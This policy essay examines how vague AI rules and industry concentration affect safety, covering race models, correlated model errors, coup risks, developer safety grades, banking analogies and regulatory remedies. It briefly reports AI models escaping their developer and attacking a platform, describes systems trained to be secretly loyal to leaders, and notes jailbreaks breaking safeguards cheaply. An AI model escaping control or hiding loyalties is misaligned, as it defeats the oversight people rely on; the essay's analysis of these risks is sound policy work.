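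Foreign labs are not yet equally strong, and the leading open-weight developers, which are mostly Chinese, are some months behind. In Gan's model, a lab eight months behind still has about 55 percent of the leader's odds of winning the prize, so a trailing rival adds less pressure than an equally strong one, but still a substantial amount.

Foreign rivals also weaken a common rule that binds only American labs, because companies abroad would keep racing and officials at home would come under pressure to relax the rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. The paper predicts that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make cooperation on it harder.

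However, an international agreement could extend a common rule to other countries, whereas American merger policy can't consolidate Chinese companies. Whether China would join depends partly on what it expects America to do. Supporters of a national race tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that they probably overestimate the gains, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, merging American labs into a national champion to beat China could provoke China to race.

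### Where competition does not speed things up

Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either launch a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it first and launch later. The first to launch wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to launch too early. But if testing reveals little and the two systems are similar, each firm has a reason to let the other go first and learn from what happens. The firms may then launch fewer systems than would maximise their joint profits.

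Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. In the model, competing firms rush to launch when that probability is low and launch too little, from their own point of view, when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither firm launches early, whether they compete or coordinate. Too few launches for the firms may still suit the public, since the firms bear only part of the harm. A merger would therefore slow launches in the low range and could speed them up in the middle range.

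The race models fit application developers least well, because a maker of hiring or medical software seldom expects a prize large enough to justify risking a catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one company's language model. These firms lose reputation or face penalties when the model makes mistakes, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the supplier of the language model may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment.

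Tsoy's paper deals with everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't contradict the race models. It applies to the part of the industry where vague rules are most likely to reduce the number of firms, and it suggests that losing competitors there would weaken the incentive to invest in safety. The result depends on mistakes hurting the seller. A travel agency hears from an angry customer, but a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out. In that case, suppliers would have little reason to fix the bias, however many of them compete.

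## How having fewer AI developers could raise risk

When there are fewer AI developers, more customers depend on each remaining company, governments find it harder to do without that company, and fewer outsiders know enough to catch its mistakes. Most race models leave out these effects, and in those models fewer developers means less haste and so less danger.

### One flaw, many users

Suppose that businesses rely on AI for work worth 100 a year. Any supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and a failure wipes out the work of all its customers. With a single supplier, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. With five suppliers that each serve a fifth of the customers, it is the same, 5 × 0.05 × 20 = 5. But the chance of losing all 100 is 5 percent with one supplier, while with five that fail independently it is

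0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in three million. The price of this safety is more frequent trouble on a small scale, because the chance that at least one of the five fails is 23 percent.

Small failures are also easier to repair, because customers can switch suppliers. If one of five equal suppliers went down, the other four would each have to handle 25 percent more work. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to models. If usage is roughly proportional to spending, an Anthropic outage would require its competitors to handle more than twice their normal volume.

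One supplier's mistake can spread widely. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A company's market share can therefore understate how much depends on it.

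The one-in-three-million figure assumes that suppliers fail independently, but evidence suggests that AI models don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

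Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the data on 71 models, two models from the same developer agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different developers. Raising the accuracy of both models by one standard deviation added about 14 points to their agreement. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models given 64 stock-trading scenarios. The researchers set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the rest. The remaining trades were more alike among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

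Ross and colleagues also give a formula for how much variety can achieve. If σ² is the variance of one model's errors and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average error of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In their data σ² is 0.021 and the second term is 0.010, so the variance is 0.021 with one model and 0.012 with five, and it approaches 0.010 as more are added. Most of the benefit comes from the first few suppliers, and about half of the risk remains however many there are.

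In the earlier example, if half of each supplier's 5 percent chance of failure comes from a flaw that all five share, the chance of losing everything is about 2.5 percent. Having five suppliers then halves the risk of a total loss instead of almost eliminating it.

The best reply to the worry about shared failure is that models from many suppliers can still share the same flaw. One reason is that developers train on much of the same public internet. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation can pass a large model's exploitable defects to every smaller model trained from it. If most small developers distil the same few leading models, losing some of those developers reduces variety by less than the number of companies lost suggests.

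Critics also dispute how to measure similarity between models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the result depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. A surprising election result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so those figures probably overstate how much the models share a defect.

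Shared errors matter less for outages, bankruptcies and government orders, which usually affect one company at a time. When June's export controls made Anthropic's models unavailable, a customer with a second supplier could keep working. For failures like these, the original calculation, which treats suppliers as independent, is more accurate.

Kim and colleagues tested this directly in hiring software, where vague rules are more likely to reduce the number of suppliers. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top-rated quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers all used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none. If each employer had instead picked applicants independently at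 random, the figure would be 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, even though the models' errors were correlated. Some of the remaining 20 percent were presumably unsuited to the job.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) nevertheless doubt that using a single algorithm makes systematic exclusion more likely. One reason for doubt, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the number of jobs doesn't change. If 20 employers have one vacancy each, about 20 people get hired either way, and applicants whom everyone wants can choose the job they like best. Good applicants whom the shared model misjudges are worse off, because they have no second chance.

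### Companies that governments can't afford to stop

A regulator can order a dangerous product off the market or fine the company that makes it. Both become harder when no other company can replace it. If a country's hospitals, tax offices and army all ran on one company's models, switching off an unsafe model would also stop their work. Officials might then tolerate a danger that they would not accept from a start-up.

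*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over computing, cloud services, data and models already creates dependencies that public institutions and governments find difficult to escape. It says competing products are not enough, because customers must also be able to negotiate terms, change providers and have decisions reviewed. Governments are also becoming bigger customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A government that uses a company's models in war has a reason to be lenient with that company.

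The way AI is financed creates a similar problem. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), the Democratic senator Adam Schiff writes that companies are paying for AI with opaque debt from an increasingly consolidated group of investors and lenders. These backers may be assuming that taxpayers will rescue them, as in 2008. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a bailout.

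A company can borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and has a 10 percent chance each year of failing and repaying nothing. Lenders need about $1 billion a year in extra interest to cover that risk. If they expect the government to repay them in half of such failures, they need only about $500 million. The company saves about $500 million a year, ten times the cost of the hypothetical 100-person compliance team described earlier, while a small competitor that nobody would rescue saves nothing. Concentration could therefore make borrowing cheaper for the largest companies, which could concentrate the industry further.

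AI companies might still expect to be rescued even if there were more of them. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argued in *Too Many to Fail* (2007) that a regulator will let a single failing bank close but will rescue some banks when many fail together, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. Similarly, five AI companies that all borrowed to buy the same kind of chips could fail in the same month.

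There is little evidence so far that any AI company is too important to restrain. The government went ahead with the June export controls even though they hit one of the largest developers. This may have been easier because customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If so, the government might find it harder to restrain a company that became the one dominant supplier.

### Control of advanced AI by a few people

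Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than human experts could remove this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that are loyal to one person. A company's leaders could train systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to those leaders, and use them to build later generations with the same hidden loyalty. Or a few people could reserve the most powerful tools for hacking, weapons design and political strategy for themselves.

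They think the danger is significantly higher if there is only one leading developer. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems for hidden loyalties, and the government and army would depend on a single source. They still see a serious risk with several developers, partly because a small lead could suddenly become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after it fully automates AI research. A competitor four months behind would then be about as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

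Some American politicians want a single developer. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object that a system strong enough to dominate other countries would give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, predicts that a single project would mean less racing between Western companies and probably stronger security, but also much more concentrated power. The project would have no competitor with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker.

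Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western AI companies into a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question "very unclear". It thinks regulation could control much of the racing between these companies, so merging them would gain little, and that a merger could lead China to speed up. A single project could adopt rules on transparency and access, but its leaders could drop them later, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good products to survive.

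More projects could also raise the risk of a coup, because each one adds a group of people who might attempt it. Suppose each project's leaders have a 2 percent chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. The chance of a successful coup is then 1 percent. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6 percent. Five projects are therefore safer only if scrutiny from competitors cuts the success rate from 50 percent to about 10 percent or less. Scrutiny may well do that, but nobody has data on it.

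More projects also give thieves more targets. If a foreign spy agency had a 10 percent chance of stealing the model from any one laboratory, it would have a 41 percent chance of stealing at least one model if there were five laboratories. Forethought replies that governments could require strong security everywhere and that a single project would attract more serious attacks.

These risks rise most when the number of developers falls from two to one, the same step that makes the race much safer in Gan's model. A policy that makes the race safer by leaving only one developer would also leave no outside company able to check that developer, while a common speed limit would not.

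Experts rated both competitive dynamics, meaning the race, and the centralization of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The 272 specialists rated the risks in three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that the race would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, where a catastrophe means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democracy.

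Even with practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from centralized power above 10 percent, but their estimate for the race was no longer above that level. This fits Forethought's view that the race is easier to regulate. The figures are opinions about events that have never happened, and the experts may have imagined very different catastrophes for the two risks.

### Fewer outsiders looking for faults

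A company has little reason to publicise its own failures, so exposing them depends largely on outsiders. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, detected an automated attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

Competitors can be useful critics because they understand the technology and gain customers when a rival looks careless. Forethought adds that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. But a company that accuses a rival of hiding incidents invites questions about its own, and three companies may be more comfortable staying silent than ten would be.

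Open-weight developers also contribute by releasing models that anyone can study. Kim and colleagues had to use the dataset of open models to test whether models with the same design make the same mistakes, because developers of closed models often don't disclose the design. If unclear liability for modified copies drives out open-weight developers, researchers will lose some of the best models to study. But criminals can study and modify the same models, so losing them might improve security.

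Smaller companies may also help society to cope when something goes wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model caused it. It includes fixing software flaws quickly, spotting forged evidence, and keeping a hospital running when its main system fails. Many of the tools for this come from application developers, the group that vague rules are most likely to shrink. A large company could sell the same tools, but if a hospital's main system and backup come from the same supplier, one failure could disable both.

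Most outside checking, however, doesn't require many developers. Research groups and universities can test three companies as well as thirty if the companies give them access. The checks would fail mainly if one developer moved so far ahead that outsiders could no longer understand its systems, the situation Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Whether the safer companies survive

The effect of losing a developer also depends on which one it is. If careless companies left and careful ones took over their customers, concentration could reduce risk even if no company changed its behavior. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, publishes the broadest comparison of developers. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates of computing power for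 the five developers that Epoch covers.

| Developer | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 chip equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.6 million |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.0 million |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.6 million |
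| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – |

The three highest-rated companies already receive about 95 percent of business spending on model access. The industry's average score is about 2.4 when weighted by that spending, compared with 1.3 when every company counts equally.

Size alone doesn't explain the grades. Alibaba is far bigger than Anthropic but scored a third as high, and xAI received an F despite its enormous computing resources. Some of the gap reflects how much companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and four concern published safety frameworks, so a small laboratory that is careful but publishes little would do badly. The grades may therefore partly measure whether a company can afford a policy department.

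Tests of the models themselves give a different order. The research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300. Google has more money than almost any other developer, so it could have afforded better protection. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a separate independent comparison of how models behave as agents.

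Even the highest grade for preparing for threats to human survival was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received, and six of the nine companies failed. Anthropic has retreated from its pledge to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped theirs. Rankings also change quickly. In about six months, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mergers and closures are permanent, so they could leave customers with a company that was safe when they chose it but no longer is.

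Vague rules also don't reliably keep the more careful companies in business. If companies with little to lose ignore a vague standard, as the compliance model described earlier predicts, a careful small company has higher costs than its careless competitors and may close first, unless its customers insist on evidence of compliance.

### The same dispute about banks

Economists have argued since at least 1990 about whether competition makes banks more dangerous. Their debate is useful for thinking about AI because banks, like AI developers, can impose losses on people who had no say in their decisions.

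In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that competition makes banks reckless. A bank that fails loses its future profits. Suppose a gamble earns a bank 4 but carries a 10 percent chance of ruin. A bank with future profits worth 50 refuses, because the average loss of 5 exceeds the gain. If new competitors cut those profits to 30, the average loss falls to 3 and the bank accepts. Insured depositors don't object, because the government protects their money. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought those banks were safer.

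John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that borrowers choose risks too. A business might borrow 100 and choose between a safe project that returns 120 and a risky one that returns 140 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project earns the owner 15 and the risky one earns 0.4 × 35 = 14 on average, so the owner chooses the safe project. If a bank with few competitors charges 10 percent, the safe project earns 10 and the risky one 0.4 × 30 = 12, so the owner chooses the risky project and the bank's loan becomes more dangerous.

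David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) combined the two effects. Higher interest rates make borrowers riskier, but they also earn banks more from the borrowers who repay, which covers some of the losses. In their model, the risk of bank failure can fall as the number of banks grows from one to a few, then rise as many more enter.

The evidence from banking is mixed on whether concentration raises risk. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) studied 69 countries and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets. They also found fewer crises where the law put fewer obstacles in the way of competition, so concentration is not the same as a lack of competition. Boyd, De Nicoló and Abu Al Jalal (2006) found that individual banks were more likely to fail in concentrated markets. Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss (2009)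 found that in 23 developed countries, banks with more market power made riskier loans but held enough extra capital to be safer overall.

Keeley's argument carries over to AI only in part. Concentration can increase both the profits a developer already earns, which it has reason to protect, and the profits it hopes to win by being first, which give it a reason to hurry. A bank's charter value is also at least comparable to the losses its failure would cause, while a developer's future profits could be tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

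Boyd and De Nicoló's argument could apply to AI companies' customers. If a merger among the leaders made closed models even more expensive, more businesses would probably move to open-weight ones, which had the weakest results in the tracker Whitehead describes. Nobody has measured how many would switch.

After more than thirty years, researchers still disagree about whether concentration makes banking riskier, even though they can count failed banks, and AI has no comparable record. For AI, the best-supported claim is that depending on a single developer would be dangerous, because a second supplier limits outages and can expose misconduct. It is much less certain that five frontier developers are safer than three, because their AI systems share many errors and models of AI races predict less risk with fewer developers.

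## Writing rules that do not favour size

Nobody knows how many AI developers would be safest, so lawmakers have little reason to let a rule's vague wording determine the number by accident. A better rule would prevent as much harm while making it cheaper to find out what the law requires. Several popular remedies achieve only one of these aims.

### Safe harbours, guidance and advance rulings

A safe harbour is a list of exact steps that the law accepts as compliance. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to persuade the regulator. The "qualified mortgage" in American banking law works like this.

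The effect of a safe harbour depends on how much care it requires. In the earlier model of a slightly vague standard, the law would require about 5 units of care. A company with 6 at stake spent nothing, one with 10 spent 6.0, and one with 100 spent 6.5. With a safe harbour at 5.9, all three would spend 5.9, so the smallest would start to comply and the largest would cut back a little. A safe harbour at 6.5 would help only the largest company, because the other two would find it too expensive. Small firms therefore gain nothing from a safe harbour that copies what the industry's leaders already do.

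Europe's safe harbours are technical standards. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives its signatories no such presumption, so a company could follow all of it and still have to defend itself.

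Official guidance is quicker to write, and taxpayers bear the cost. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that, in the medical device research described earlier, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the American regulator issued formal guidance on nine kinds of device. The form of the guidance also matters. In interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, people involved in approving devices described small firms that relied on scarce and expensive consultants because they had no useful templates or examples. A completed sample file might help such a firm more than another hundred pages of explanation.

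A clarification can also remove most of a duty. Under the AI Act, companies are expected to give their staff a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that, after the 2026 amendments, the law requires no specific outcome, and in practice companies should document their training programmes. This rule is clear and cheap to follow, but an attendance list doesn't show whether staff learned anything.

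An advance ruling answers one company's question before it acts. The American tax authority sells these rulings, and each one protects only the taxpayer who asked for it. A company could misuse the system by describing its plans incompletely, so a ruling should lapse if the facts differ from the company's description. Private rulings can also favour large firms. In 2016 the European Commission decided that two Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal advantage worth up to €13 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. If regulators published every ruling on AI with the company's name removed, a start-up could use an answer that a larger rival had paid for.

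### Supervised trials

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space where companies can test a product in real-world conditions before selling it. The AI Act exempts participants from its fines if they follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox, for financial technology, and 111 companies entered it between 2016 and 2019. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) pairs 38 of these companies with other fast-growing start-ups founded in the same industry and year, and follows both groups for up to three years before and after the sandbox companies entered.

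The sandbox companies raised money in 17.4 percent of quarters, compared with 12.8 percent for the others. But they had raised money in 19.6 percent of quarters before entering and 16.2 percent afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mostly selected companies that already appealed to investors. With only 38 pairs, their study could easily have missed a modest benefit. They cite Cornelli and colleagues, who found that companies raised about 15 percent more after entering, and think differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.

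The evidence on competitors is more encouraging. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money four quarters later. Hellmann and colleagues checked nine timings for each outcome, so chance could explain some of these results, though the strongest was significant at the 1 percent level. They suggest that other firms copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could offer the same. The study did not measure harm to customers, so it can't show whether the sandbox kept them safe.

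A sandbox that admits about 28 companies a year can clarify the law for an industry only if the regulator publishes what it learns. Companies may also apply mainly to gain credibility. Hellmann and colleagues quote a Deloitte report in which participants said admission had made them more credible to investors and customers.

EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one AI sandbox each, only four months before the high-risk duties for hiring software begin. According to a European Parliament summary, the AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller firms. In September the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes, but they would not be binding, so authorities in different countries could still interpret the same phrase differently.

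### Public testing

A public body can build a test once so that each company doesn't have to build its own. If a good test of hiring software needs 10,000 labelled cases at €50 each, it costs €500,000. Two hundred companies each building their own would spend €100 million. A levy on revenue could pay for such tests without burdening small firms. Raising €50 million from an industry with €100 billion in revenue would take a levy of 0.05 percent, or €3,000 for a company with €6 million in revenue.

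Companies can cheat by training their products on the test questions, so testers have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Testers also have to check that each company sells the version it submitted.

The EU can legally test the most capable models but has few people to do it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If ten developers each released four models a year, the unit would have less than one person-year for each model.

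Private auditors could add capacity. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private partnership to set standards and a market of auditors to check compliance. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock predicted this problem with Anthropic's draft bill. A regulator could assign auditors instead.

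### Lighter duties and compulsory insurance

Lighter duties for small firms are the most direct way to help them. The 2026 amendments extended several concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) by ACT, an industry group that lobbied for the change. These include simpler technical documents and a quality management system scaled to the company's size. Scaling the quality system could matter a great deal, because setting one up made up most of the 40-person company's estimated first-year bill.

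Companies could split themselves up to stay below a revenue limit, which is why California counts the revenue of affiliates. The bigger problem is that a small company can build a dangerous product, so reducing small companies' paperwork is easier to defend than holding them to a lower safety standard.

American medical devices provide evidence on duties that depend on the product instead of the firm. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device whose rules the regulator had eased with types whose rules it had not. Easing the rules led to more and better new technologies, especially from small firms with little regulatory experience, and more firms entered the market. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, published a summary of this research, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, which adds that easing the rules can make products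 safer. But regulators already knew these devices well, and no regulator has comparable experience with frontier AI.

Compulsory insurance works in the opposite direction, because it makes firms take into account disasters they could not pay for. Suppose a company with €6 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €100 million in damage. On average it would lose €6,000 a year, and other people would bear the remaining €94,000. A precaution that costs €20,000 a year and halves the risk would save the company only €3,000 a year, so it would not pay for it. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge at least €100,000 a year, and could offer a discount of about €50,000 to a company that took the precaution.

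A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers then did much less environmental damage. Those with the worst records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so the industry became more concentrated as well as safer. Large drillers' violations of water rules did not change noticeably.

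Insurance turns the unknown legal risk of a vague rule into a yearly bill, though it doesn't clarify the rule. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or help them avoid liability through box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers have less scope to improve safety where risks are small or come from ordinary product faults, because customers already punish careless sellers. Trout therefore prefers a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks from a few large developers, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Small makers of hiring software would not need to buy this insurance. Premiums would be hard to set, since no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe from which an insurer could learn.

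### Review dates and the case for vagueness

A fixed review date lets lawmakers begin with loose wording and tighten it later. It also gives companies a reason to delay investment, just as a promise of guidance within a year does. Lawmakers could promise to let products already on sale follow the old rules for three years, but then companies would hurry to launch before the review, and faulty products would stay on sale longer.

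Europe's late standards show that setting a date isn't enough to make rules clear. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the Act's built-in experimentation makes its rules less stable. Limiting each review to a few announced questions, such as the computing threshold, would reduce this instability.

Lawmakers also have good reasons to leave some wording open. An exact rule can become outdated while they are still debating it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states added one later. A closed list of dangerous systems written in 2021 could easily have missed the technology behind ChatGPT.

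Companies can also game exact tests. Singh and colleagues prove that a company can sometimes pass by combining two models that would each fail. Suppose hiring software must judge at least 70 percent of men and 70 percent of women correctly. One model scores 90 percent for men and 60 percent for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each applicant to one of them at random scores 75 percent for both groups and passes, although it has improved neither model. A regulator who sees only the results can't distinguish this company from one with a single model that scores 75 percent for both groups. The trick works only when a company must meet both requirements.

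A precise test can also lock in today's methods. If the law accepts a certain set of test questions as proof of safety, a developer that learns to find dangers by examining a model's internal workings gets no legal credit for it. An open duty to take "appropriate" precautions becomes more demanding as methods improve, without a new law. A clear rule may also reduce care, because some of the extra spending that vagueness causes goes towards care, as the safe-harbour example showed.

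These arguments are strongest for frontier developers, whose technology changes fastest. They are weaker for hiring software, because statisticians have long known how to measure errors. Kaplow's point about the number of firms leads to the same conclusion.

### What lawmakers can make exact now

Lawmakers can already say exactly who must comply, what they must report and by when. California's law does most of this with its computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline. New York could make it clearer when its 72-hour reporting period begins by starting it when an employee opens an incident file, or 48 hours after an automated alert that nobody has dismissed in writing. The second trigger is necessary because developers might respond to the first by opening fewer files.

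Lawmakers can't yet say how safe is safe enough. A law could define a "material" risk as a chance above 1 in 10,000, but no developer could show that its model was below that threshold. Even for a harm that testers could safely try to trigger, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 1 in 10,000. For a catastrophe, nobody knows whether the trials resemble the real danger. Until someone finds a way to measure the risk, a law can specify which dangers developers must test for, what they must publish and who checks the results, and leave the acceptable level of risk open.

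### One open term, rewritten

The AI Act's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data is a good candidate for clearer wording. For hiring software, a safe harbour might read:

*A provider meets this requirement if it has tested the product on at least 400 qualified men, 400 qualified women, 400 qualified applicants under 40 and 400 aged 40 or over, drawn at random from real applications, and tells every customer what share of each group the product wrongly screened out.*

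The number comes from the usual formula for measuring a share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

The groups overlap, so 800 qualified applicants are enough if each group makes up half of them. If one applicant in four is qualified, the company needs 3,200 applications. Two recruiters who haven't seen the product's ranking would have to read each application. At €8 per reading, the test costs €51,200, which is 0.9 percent of revenue for the 40-person company and less than 0.001 percent for a company with €6 billion in revenue.

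The clearer rule is still a heavier burden for the small firm, but the firm knows in advance what compliance will cost. It also no longer has to vouch for the data that someone else used to train the original model, because the test measures the finished product. The clearer rule would save only part of the roughly €140,000 that vagueness might cost this company, since "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy would still be open to interpretation.

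The wording sets no limit on the gap between groups, because a limit requires a choice between definitions of fairness. *Mapping AI Policy* counts at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A product that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women. To close that gap by selecting 40 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women.

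This leaves some people with less protection than a strict reading of the vague phrase might give them. A product with a large gap would meet the data requirement, and discrimination law and wary customers would be the only obstacles to its sale. The list also omits ethnicity and disability, which European employers often don't record. The test results would become outdated as the product changed, but repeating the test after every monthly update would cost the 40-person company more than €600,000 a year, so the rule could probably require only a yearly test.

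If 200 companies each ran their own test, they would spend about €10 million a year in total. A regulator could avoid most of that cost by collecting one sample and testing every product on it in private.
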